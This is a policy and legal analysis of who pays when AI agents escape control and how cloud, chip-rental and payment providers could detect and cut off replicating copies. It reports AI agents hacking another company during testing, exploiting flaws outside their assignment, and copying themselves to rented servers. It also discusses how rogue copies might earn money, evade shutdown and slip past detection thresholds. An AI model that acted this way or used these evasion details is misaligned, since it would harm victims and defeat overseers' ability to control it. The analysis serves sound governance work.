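Self-incrimination is a harder problem, because a report that an agent broke into another company may be the first evidence in a case against the developer. LawAI considers the argument for applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, to such incidents plausible but difficult. American companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so a law can compel them to report. Individual employees do have that privilege, so an engineer who restarted a test after a warning could refuse to explain why.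 In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Orkem* (1989) that the Commission can make a company hand over facts and documents but cannot force it to admit an infringement. A reporting form is therefore safer if it requires the company to describe what happened rather than say which duty it broke.

Under the Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Commission can still use the facts in it. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could also treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and monitor them instead of punishing them. The planned investigations may discourage companies from reporting. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident and may now face a formal investigation, while no one has announced a penalty for its silence about RubyGems. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent about Hugging Face, since the victim had already disclosed the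 break-in, but a developer that finds an escaped copy before anyone else does will often have that option. The safe harbour proposed earlier for attempts should cover such a developer if it reports promptly.

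## Assigning liability when an agent escapes

An escaped agent is not a legal person and usually has no money that a court can reach, so its victims have to sue a company, which could be the developer, the deployer, or the host whose machines a copy ran on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers such lawsuits to new safety rules. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle which company should pay or how careful it has to be.

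### What a victim has to prove today

To win a negligence case, a victim has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss of a kind the defendant should have foreseen.

Foreseeability is becoming easier to prove against a leading developer, because courts do not require the developer to have predicted the exact route of an escape. In May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, researchers published results from the same hacking test. GPT-5.5 captured 210 pieces of hidden data, but only 120 counted, because it got the other 90 through flaws outside its assignment. The essay *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* treats these results as a warning that the break-in was possible. They are good evidence that agents stray from their assignments, although using the wrong flaw in a test is very different from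 attacking another company. A small firm that rents a model to handle invoices has probably never seen such results, so a victim would find it harder to show that the firm should have expected an escape.

Carelessness is harder to prove because the evidence is in the developer's own logs and the industry has no settled standard of care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. That is probably true for a developer that acted on what it recorded, but a record of an alarm the developer ignored would help the victim's case.

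A defendant might also blame the agent's own choices. Courts sometimes hold that a third person's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation, but an agent is not a person. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to Humanoid Liability's *AI Legislation*. The victim must still prove the other elements of the claim.

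A negligence claim can fail because of the type of loss, even when the carelessness is obvious. American courts often reject claims for purely financial loss, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. An online shop that loses a week's sales because an agent took over its servers could have its claim rejected for this reason.

Product liability removes some of these difficulties, since a seller can be liable for a defective product without having been careless in making it. But a victim alleging a defective design usually has to show that a safer design was available, which is hard for a model whose behaviour nobody fully understands. Courts are also unsure whether models are products, as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, complains in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, however, a court let a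 product claim over a chatbot proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The institute has written a model state bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), that would define frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

Product liability might not cover an agent that escapes during internal testing, because product law traditionally applies to things a company sells or distributes. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is similarly limited to software that companies put on the market, starting from 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

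Liability is even harder to assign when there are several possible defendants. The developer can point out that the deployer gave the agent its passwords, the deployer can say that it could not inspect the model, and the host can say that it did not know what it was hosting. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill on product liability for AI, offers one solution. According to Stone's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the bill would let a deployer ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer is available and solvent.

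### Three doctrines about escape and danger

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. Courts developed several forms of strict liability for things that are dangerous when they escape.

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke into old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The owner had not been careless himself, but the English courts made him pay. Under their rule, a person who brings something onto his land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Keepers of wild animals have a similar responsibility. American law has a doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which covers work such as blasting. Under the third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when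 everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

| Element | Doctrine | Does an escaped agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant kept the dangerous thing | *Rylands*, wild animals | Yes for whoever ran the model; doubtful for someone who only published its weights |
| It left a place the defendant controlled | *Rylands* | Yes if the weights moved; doubtful if they stayed |
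| The use is extraordinary, or not common | *Rylands*, Restatement | Depends on how narrowly the court describes the activity |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Restatement | Probably for the strongest models, but not if a simple precaution would have worked |
| The harm is of the right kind | *Rylands* (harm to land), Restatement (physical harm) | Usually not, since most of the losses are financial |

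Software can presumably escape in the sense that *Rylands* requires, even though the original stays behind when an agent copies its weights. In a similar case in 1966, auctioneers sued a research institute over foot-and-mouth virus that had allegedly escaped from its laboratory. They lost because they were claiming for income lost when cattle markets closed and had no land that the virus had harmed, and the virus's ability to multiply did not affect the outcome.

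The Hugging Face intrusion is a harder case, because the weights apparently never left OpenAI. In *Stannard v Gore* (2012), a fire that began in a tyre workshop spread to the neighbouring building. The Court of Appeal rejected the *Rylands* claim partly because the tyres, unlike the fire, had not escaped. OpenAI could similarly argue that the dangerous thing was the model, which never left its premises, even though its agents' commands did.

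Whether the activity is in common use depends on how a court describes it. More than a billion people use AI, and companies run agents for routine office work. A handful of companies train frontier models, but a developer could compare itself to an electricity supplier, whose power lines courts tend to treat as common because they reach nearly every home. A victim would have a stronger case by describing the activity as testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off, which few companies do.

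Because of the reasonable-care element, a developer's carelessness can, oddly, weaken a strict liability claim against it, though it would strengthen a negligence claim. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a chemical leak from a railway car because careful handling would have prevented it. An AI developer that had switched off its monitors could similarly argue that reasonable care would have prevented the agent's escape.

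The law on animals has the most useful rule for agents that nobody controls. Under Britain's Animals Act 1971, a keeper who loses an animal remains its keeper until someone else becomes one. If an AI statute adopted this rule, a deployer would remain liable for a copy of its agent running on a hacked server, and an owner would remain liable for an agent they launched and abandoned. A court could not easily reach the same result by analogy, because the Act applies only to animals.

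### A model bill for catastrophic harm

In July 2026 the institute published a second model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. It would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, so victims would not have to satisfy the Restatement's test.

| Clause | Rule | Effect on an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths, substantial injury to 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion of property damage | Smaller escapes fall outside the bill |
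| Who is liable | Every frontier developer in the "chain of development", including the developer of a base model that another frontier developer fine-tuned | The victim can recover everything from any one of them |
| Who is exempt | Independent deployers, hosts, resellers, universities and users | Victims can still sue them under other laws |
| Excluded defences | That the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or with intent of its own | Covers the usual excuses for an escape |
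| Open weights | Liability for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release | Includes models that others derive from the weights |
| Contracts | No forced arbitration, liability waivers or clauses making customers cover the developer's liability | The developer cannot pass the bill to a deployer |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits within six years of discovering the injury; state penalties of up to $5 million per violation, uncapped for critical infrastructure | The penalties are in addition to compensation |

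The institute gives two reasons in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026): frontier development is comparable to blasting and storing explosives, and victims cannot prove negligence when a few laboratories hold all the evidence. The argument about evidence is strong, but the comparison with explosives is weaker, because nearly all uses of a frontier model harm nobody and the bill would simply declare the activity legally dangerous.

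The bill and the institute's summary differ on which models are covered. The summary describes a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill defines a frontier model by its abilities and applies the threshold to the company, which must have conducted at least one training run of that size. A small model could therefore be covered if it came from a large developer, but not if it came from a smaller one. The bill's version is better for addressing replication, since small models can copy themselves, but it still misses small developers.

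The open-weight clause also needs redrafting. The bill makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm from a frontier model, then makes those who publish weights liable for foreseeable harm over five years. If the second rule replaces the first, publishing a model would reduce its developer's liability, which the drafters presumably did not intend.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that had published both could therefore avoid liability even if its carelessness let an agent escape and cause $1 billion of damage. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

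### Smaller losses and near misses

Most escapes will probably cause losses far below $1 billion, and the SAFE AI Act discussion draft is more useful for those. Hashim and colleagues say it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and they mention no minimum loss. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also hold developers responsible, even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

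The word "unintended" in the SAFE AI Act will need a definition. If a criminal launches an agent that copies itself across a hospital network, the agent does what the criminal intended but not what the developer intended. Limiting the provision to actions that nobody intended would be fairer to developers, who could otherwise have to pay for every fraud committed with their products. But it would leave the hospital with a claim against a criminal whom the police may never find.

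Compensation alone gives developers too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. A developer can't pay more than it owns, so any damage beyond that amount adds nothing to what it pays. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed that courts add punitive damages when a model causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. Courts would base those damages on the disaster that could have happened.

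Suppose an escaped agent causes $40 million in losses, and the court finds that the same failure carried a one-in-1,000 chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $500 million, so the developer would pay $540 million. If several such incidents are likely for each catastrophe, the court would have to divide the $500 million among them to avoid charging for the same risk more than once.

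This would give a developer a reason to worry about the catastrophe while it can still pay. But the award depends on the estimated chance of catastrophe. If that chance were one in 10,000, the punitive damages would fall from $500 million to $50 million, and no court has a reliable way to choose between the two figures. American law would also have to change, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court has held that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, which would rule out the $500 million award in most cases. A nine-to-one limit would allow $360 million.

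Weil's proposal also requires a victim. If a developer finds and deletes an escaped copy before it harms anyone, nobody can sue, so punitive damages cannot replace a duty to report near misses.

### Whether hacking law reaches the developer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly did what OpenAI's agents did would be committing a crime. But *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program causes the break-in.

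The closest decision comes from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose agent logged in to customers' Amazon accounts to shop for them. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its CFAA claim. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that, under the court's reasoning, only a person can access a computer in the legal sense, so the court has to work out which person did. That was fairly easy when customers had asked the agent to shop, but it is harder with OpenAI's agents because nobody asked them to enter Hugging Face.

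The best argument for applying the CFAA to the developer is that it told its agents to hack, switched off their safeguards and knew they might stray. Criminal law sometimes treats a result as intended if the defendant knew it was practically certain. But knowing that something might happen is only recklessness, and the statute requires the access to be intentional. A prosecution over the first intrusion therefore looks weak. It would be much stronger if managers learned their agents were inside a stranger's system and let them continue.

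Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but the Act excludes claims for "the negligent design or manufacture" of software, and any developer would rely on that exclusion. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, has suggested a new right to sue developers and deployers when their agents carry out cyberattacks, with strict liability for serious injury or death.

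The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the CFAA. Accounts of the bill differ on how much fault it requires. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes liability for reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) states that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

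"Should have known" is close to ordinary negligence, which is a low standard for sending someone to prison. It suits civil claims better, because a developer could not avoid liability by choosing not to test its model's hacking ability. The law could sensibly require negligence for compensation and recklessness for a criminal conviction.

Britain has a similar gap. Its main hacking statute dates from 1990, and in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm should be an offence.

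### One escape that costs $40 million

Suppose the invoice agent from the earlier example copies itself to a rented server, breaks into 200 businesses and causes $40 million of loss. Of that, $3 million is damaged equipment, and the rest is stolen money and lost sales. A jury finds that the developer ignored signs that the model tended to escape, the deployer gave the agent unnecessary passwords, and the host ignored a warning for a week. The jury assigns them 50%, 35% and 15% of the responsibility, or $20 million, $14 million and $6 million. The deployer is a small firm with only $2 million.

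| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Host pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its own share | $20m | $2m | $6m | $12m |
| Each owes the whole sum and can recover the others' shares from them | $32m | $2m | $6m | Nothing |
| Solvent companies divide the shortfall in proportion to fault | $29.2m | $2m | $8.8m | Nothing |
| Developer strictly liable, with no contribution from the others | $40m | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
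| Restatement strict liability, if it applies to the developer | $3m | Nothing | Nothing | $37m |
| ARCH Act, without disruption of critical infrastructure | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $40m |

States differ on the first three rules. The second and third are better for victims, who did not choose to deal with an insolvent deployer. The third also seems fairest between the companies, because it divides the missing $12 million between the developer and the host. The last row shows only what victims would get under the ARCH Act. They could still sue for negligence, and if the agent significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, the developer would owe the full $40 million under the Act.

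All of this assumes that the victims can prove carelessness. The main economic argument for strict liability is that they may be unable to, which weakens the developer's incentive to take precautions. Suppose monitoring that costs $5 million would reduce the chance of this escape by 20 percentage points. If the developer were strictly liable for the full $40 million, monitoring would reduce its expected liability by $8 million, so it would pay for the monitoring. Under negligence, if victims had only a 30% chance of proving their case and the developer would then owe $20 million, monitoring would reduce its expected liability by only $1.2 million, so it would not pay for the monitoring.

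### Innovation and the careless deployer

Developers' strongest objection to strict liability is that they would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit. If a model helps a hospital cure patients, most of the value goes to the patients, so full liability could discourage useful products. This is a reason to limit strict liability to dangers such as replication and hacking, where the ability to do harm unsupervised is a small part of what customers pay for. Other harms, such as those from a chatbot's bad recipe, can remain under the ordinary liability rules.

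Strict liability for the developer alone can also make deployers careless. The invoice firm decides which passwords its agent gets, and it will choose them less carefully if the developer always pays. The statute should therefore let a developer recover from a deployer that ignored clear instructions. This would be better than the ARCH Act's exemption, which leaves a careless deployer liable only under other laws.

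Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an alternative in which companies get immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity could encourage companies to be more open, but it leaves victims to bear the losses from an escape. The safe harbour proposed earlier for escape attempts is better because it waives fines without cancelling victims' claims.

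### Insurance, open weights and identical copies

Liability has little effect on a company that cannot pay. The usual proposal is to require insurance, as with cars. If an AI developer had to carry $1 billion of cover and had a 0.5% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, the fair annual premium would be $5 million before the insurer's costs. A frontier company could easily afford that, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the company's containment and charge more if it was poor.

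Insurers have little claims history for escaped agents, and one escape could harm thousands of their customers at once. American nuclear power faced a similar problem. Each nuclear site carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident exceeds that amount, every reactor operator contributes to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Frontier developers could form such a pool, and each would then have a financial interest in the others' security. But a pool of that size would not cover a $500 billion catastrophe, so the law cannot rely on liability alone for the worst cases.

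Open-weight models are harder to insure because the developer cannot see who is running them. A publisher liable for every copy indefinitely could probably not buy insurance at any price, which would in practice end open release. The ARCH Act's five-year limit helps, but a model can still be dangerous after that. It seems fairer to make whoever launched the agent the keeper, and to hold the publisher liable only if its model was clearly better at replicating than those already available. That threshold matches the test proposed earlier for refusing a release permit.

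Some agents will have no traceable keeper. British motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. A levy on developers and large deployers could fund similar compensation without proof of fault. Developers that never let an agent escape would object to paying for others, as careful drivers do. Varying the levy with a model's replication score would partly address this objection.

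Copying also makes it difficult to prove causation. If three firms each lose control of an agent built on the same open model, a victim may be unable to tell whose agent attacked it, because the weights are identical. Each firm could then argue that the victim has not proved that firm's agent was responsible. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), in which a woman could not identify which company had made the drug that injured her. The court let her recover from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares.

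A court could divide the loss by the number of copies descended from each firm's agent. If investigators traced 600 copies to the first firm, 300 to the second and 100 to the third, the firms would pay $24 million, $12 million and $4 million of a $40 million loss. But the number of copies is a crude measure, because one copy may do most of the damage. Instructions and memory files can identify an agent's origin when its weights cannot. If a firm can use them to show that its copies did not attack the victim, it should not have to pay.

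## Using cloud and payment providers as enforcement points

Compensating people for damage does not stop an AI agent that has no traceable keeper. The agent still needs a computer to run on, and it has to pay for one unless it steals it. Cloud and payment providers can therefore cut it off even when a court cannot find anyone to punish.

### What each company can see and stop

Suppose an escaped copy of the invoice agent sells small jobs online. A client pays by card, and the agent converts the money into a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency token meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. It then spends the tokens on a rented server. The companies it might depend on each see a different part of its affairs:

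| Company | What it can see | What it can stop | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud firm | Account, payments, chip use, volume of traffic | The server | What the software on the server is doing |
| Chip rental market, which matches renters with owners of spare GPUs | Account, payments, hours rented | The rental | What happens on a machine that a stranger owns |
| Model-serving company | Every request and reply | The account | Agents that run their own model |
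| Bank | Account holder, balance, payments | Payments and withdrawals | Who really directs the account |
| Card network | Card, seller, amount | The transaction | What the purchase is for |
| Stablecoin issuer | Wallet addresses and amounts | Its own tokens, by freezing them | Who controls a wallet |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | Its customers' identities and trades | Conversions and withdrawals | Transfers between outside wallets |

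Model-serving companies can see the most of an agent's activity because its reasoning passes through their machines. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 experts about how outsiders might detect an AI system beyond human control. It considers network traffic to these companies the most reliable place to look, since only a few cloud providers can supply the computing power frontier models need to run.

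That argument is persuasive for frontier models and for scaffold copies that call a commercial model, but it doesn't apply to a copy that runs its own weights. Air and colleagues found that such a copy needed no outside service once the transfer was complete, and two of the models they tested are small enough to run on a high-end consumer graphics card. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to local machines.

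By one estimate, the chance of spotting replication across servers is low from public information but high with regulatory access to providers' records. This is a good argument for a legal duty to give regulators that access, because the companies that hold the records are mostly not the ones looking for escaped agents. Pooling records across providers also matters. In Palisade's demonstration on three continents, the four machines came from three rental companies, so no company's own records would have shown the whole chain.

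### What one copy costs to run

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest open-weight model Palisade tested, is far smaller than Kimi K3 and runs on two H100 chips. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per chip per hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price was $3.53. Running one copy for a month, or about 730 hours, would cost about $4,000 at the index price and $5,150 at the advertised price.

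An agent might find a cheaper option. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which collects listings from two rental markets, gave a typical price of $1.38 an hour in mid-November for one 96-gigabyte card. If one machine had two of these cards, it could hold the model's 119 gigabytes of weights for about $2,000 a month. Such prices are volatile, and the cheapest price for one type of A100 had doubled within a week.

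A cloud firm would have no reason to notice a customer spending $4,000 a month on two chips. Many small software companies spend more.

### Rules on renting computing power

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, proposed know-your-customer checks for cloud firms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), American providers of rented servers and their foreign resellers would have to identify foreign customers and report them to the department. They would also have to report when a foreign customer trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could bar particular people or countries from American cloud services (National Law Review).

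The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not enacted, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no steps after the consultation closed on 29 April 2024.

The identity check would have been the useful part of the proposal for dealing with an escaped agent, but the proposal was about foreigners, and an agent has no nationality. A replication statute should require the provider to establish that an identifiable person or company is responsible for the account, wherever they are based.

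California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to record a customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment when the customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Operators would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down whatever such a customer was using to train or operate models. The phrase "or operate" fits an escaped agent, but the agent would never have used enough computing power to trigger these requirements.

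The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that will sell large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Data centres must check who owns their customers. Since 2009, the government had held that renting out computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

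Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the rule starts at roughly 760 H100s, while one copy of the Qwen model uses two.

| Threshold | Level | Two-chip copies needed to reach it |
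|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, training run | 10^26 operations | About 19,000, running at full speed for a month |
| SB 1047, size of a computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second | About 50,000 at once |
| November 2026 export rule | 12 million units | About 380 in one data centre or linked group |

Thresholds such as 10^26 operations miss escaped agents because training a large model takes far more computation than running a finished one. A single copy running at full speed would need about 1,600 years to perform that many operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) has the same limitation because it aims to control frontier training. It proposes requiring large cloud companies to verify customers above set levels of computing power, keep logs and refuse unverified users.

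A rule aimed at replication would have to cover rentals of as few as one or two capable chips for more than a few days. Many students, researchers and small firms rent at that scale, so the duty would have to be much lighter than the one proposed for large training runs.

### Rules on moving money

Anti-money-laundering law already covers transactions of roughly the size a replicating agent might make. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, American banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, which is about five weeks' rent for the Qwen copy. For exchanges and other money-transfer businesses, the reporting threshold is generally $2,000. A bank can report an account without proving a crime or knowing who is behind it, so it could report one used by an agent with no known owner.

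Payment monitoring flags only transactions that look suspicious, and a monthly payment to a cloud firm does not. Identity checks are also better at catching an invented customer than a real one who opens an account and lets an AI agent run it, though a court can at least act against the real customer.

An AI agent that keeps its money in its own cryptocurrency wallet does not need a bank and may never have to identify itself. Since the end of 2024, EU law has required cryptocurrency companies to send the payer's and recipient's details with transfers, and from July 2027 it will ban them from offering anonymous accounts. Both rules apply only to companies, so they do not cover transfers between two private wallets.

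Stablecoins are easier to control than Bitcoin because the companies that issue them can freeze them. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, applies the Bank Secrecy Act to American issuers and requires them to be technically able to block or freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to. The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

A freeze order needs a legal basis, which in most cases is a suspected crime or sanctions. An agent that does honest work and pays for its servers may have committed no crime. A replication statute should therefore let a court freeze money that an agent controls when no responsible person comes forward. American courts already hear civil forfeiture cases, in which the government sues the property itself and needs no human defendant. Critics rightly complain that innocent owners struggle to get forfeited property back, so the statute should set a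 short deadline for a hearing and return the money to anyone who shows it is theirs.

### Agents that identify themselves

Payment companies have started building ways for agents to identify themselves, mostly to reassure sellers. Visa and Mastercard announced schemes in 2025 that let a seller check whether an agent is registered and acting for a cardholder. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, attaches a digitally signed record of what the user authorised the agent to buy, which helps show who agreed to what if there is a dispute.

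Coinbase's x402 protocol lets a program pay for a web service in stablecoins, request by request, without opening an account with the seller. This is convenient for legitimate agents, but the seller may learn nothing about the customer except a wallet address.

All these schemes are voluntary, and an escaped agent would not register. They would help enforcement only if the companies that sell computing power refused payments from agents with no registered principal (the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts). A law could require them to do so for GPU rentals without restricting agents that buy groceries. A stolen registration would still work until its owner noticed the theft, so the scheme also needs a quick way to cancel registrations.

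### METR's case that shutdown would fail

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) is the best-known argument that controls of this kind will not work. It considers AI agents that nobody controls, which acquire money and hardware and evade shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to their acquiring either, and judged it impractical for the authorities to shut down agents running on hidden clusters of computers.

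Revenue may not be a barrier for AI agents that can commit fraud. The FBI recorded about $2.8 billion of losses in 2024 from just one kind of fraud, in which criminals use email to trick businesses into sending them money. An agent population that took 1% of that would have $28 million a year, enough to rent hardware for about 580 copies at $4,000 a month each. But it would compete with experienced criminals, and the victims' banks would try to trace the money.

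The finding about barriers is weaker than it may sound, because several partial barriers can together stop most attempts. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of five independent checks would pass all five only about 8% of the time, though some would still succeed if many agents tried.

METR's judgement about hidden clusters looks right for small ones. Two H100s draw about 1.4 kilowatts, less than many electric kettles, so their electricity use won't reveal them. A thousand copies of the agent would draw at least 1.4 megawatts, and people would have to house, install and repair the machines. Investigators can look for those people even if they cannot recognise the agent's traffic. An agent that rents its chips cannot hide in the same way, because the provider can always switch off the machine.

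Later evidence supports METR on hardware more than on money. Palisade's agents copied themselves onto rented machines, but the researchers had provided and paid for those machines. Agents have shown much less ability to earn a steady income. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports METR's estimate that autonomous replication would need a model able to complete weeks-long tasks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% success rate on software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a METR finding that this task length doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it would have reached about 37 hours by December 2026, close to one working week. This is a rough extrapolation, and the tasks METR timed did not require an agent to hide from anyone.

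METR has since studied whether agents could start unauthorised deployments inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses this 2026 work. The suggested motive is that training rewards agents for appearing to solve hard problems by any means available, and more computing power helps them do that. A copy on its developer's own servers needs no hosting or account from an outside provider, so only the developer can catch it.

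### How quickly providers need to act

Providers can stop a population of AI copies from growing without finding every copy. Suppose a copy earns $5,000 a month and pays $4,000 in server rent, leaving $1,000 in savings. It needs four months to fund a new copy's first month. If providers shut down copies after three months on average, each copy funds an average of 0.75 new ones, and the population shrinks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* therefore goes too far in suggesting that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably.

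The result depends on prices, so enforcement that works today could fail if chip prices fell, even if the agents did not improve. If rent fell to $2,000 and income stayed the same, a copy would save enough for 1.5 new copies a month, or 4.5 over three months. Providers would then have to shut copies down within about 20 days on average to keep the number of new copies each one funds below one.

Freezing an agent's savings as well as closing its server would help, since the agent would have to start again with nothing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that copies which evade detection or earn more will tend to outnumber the others. If copies can change their instructions or weights, and so differ in more than luck, this selection could adapt them to whatever the providers look for. A regulator should keep the exact warning signs confidential and revise them often.

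### Privacy and wrongly blocked customers

Automatic blocking would mostly affect legitimate customers. Suppose a million customers rent GPUs and 100 of them are escaped agents. A detector that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 agents and about 10,000 legitimate customers. More than 99% of the flagged accounts would belong to legitimate customers, some of whom would lose a week's work or miss a deadline if the provider shut off their accounts.

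The usual remedy is to warn customers first, but a warning gives an agent time to leave. A better first step is to block the server's outgoing connections, except those to the provider's support desk, and let the work already on it continue. The customer could then have two days to show that a responsible person is behind the account. The block would still be costly for a firm that uses the server to answer customers, so the provider should need more than one warning sign before imposing it. The provider should shut the server down immediately only if a regulator or a victim has supplied good evidence of an escaped copy.

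Providers can serve as enforcement points without reading their customers' files. Billing records, chip use and traffic volume are enough for an initial check. The secure hardware that hid tee_hee_he's passwords from its developers would also hide the contents of an AI copy from the cloud provider, but the provider could still cut the power.

A thief could steal identity records, and a government could use them to find a dissident who rents a server. The law could reduce these risks by requiring providers to keep the records themselves, delete them after a fixed period and hand them over only for a named investigation. An independent verification service could reduce the risks further by confirming to the provider that a responsible person exists and revealing that person's identity only if a court orders it.

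### The cost to small providers

Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. One extra employee at $150,000 a year costs 0.015% of revenue for a provider that earns $1 billion, but 7.5% for one that earns $2 million. The i2Coalition, a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, responded to the Commerce proposal in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the definition of covered services was "expansive" and would include content delivery networks, proxy services and services that look up internet addresses.

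A replication statute can limit customer checks to companies that rent out GPUs suitable for running the model, leaving ordinary web hosts with no such duty. This would miss scaffold copies, which duplicate only the agent's software and call a model hosted elsewhere, so they can run on the cheapest server. The company serving the model can check those customers instead.

Exempting small GPU providers from verification requirements would be a mistake, because agents would move to them. A shared verification service, funded by a revenue-based levy on all providers, would lower small providers' costs without exempting them.

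### Hacked machines and uncooperative countries

Identity checks and payment rules don't help when an agent runs on a hacked cloud server, because the agent doesn't need to rent anything and the account belongs to a real customer, like the Modal customer whose program OpenAI's agents took over in July. The best sign may be a change in the customer's usual pattern, such as a sudden jump in the bill, which Bollinger and colleagues count among the financial traces worth watching. The provider's duty should be to warn the customer quickly and, if nobody answers, to block the outgoing connections. This duty would not cover a hacked office computer, which has no cloud provider.

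An American or European statute does not bind a small data centre in a country that ignores it. The November export rule suggests one source of leverage, because it still applies to chips after they are exported. A data centre that bought chips for a permitted use needs a licence if it later sells large amounts of computing to a restricted customer. Governments could similarly make future chip sales conditional on the buyer answering notices about escaped agents. This condition would not cover chips already abroad, consumer graphics cards or chips made without American technology, and some governments would resent it.

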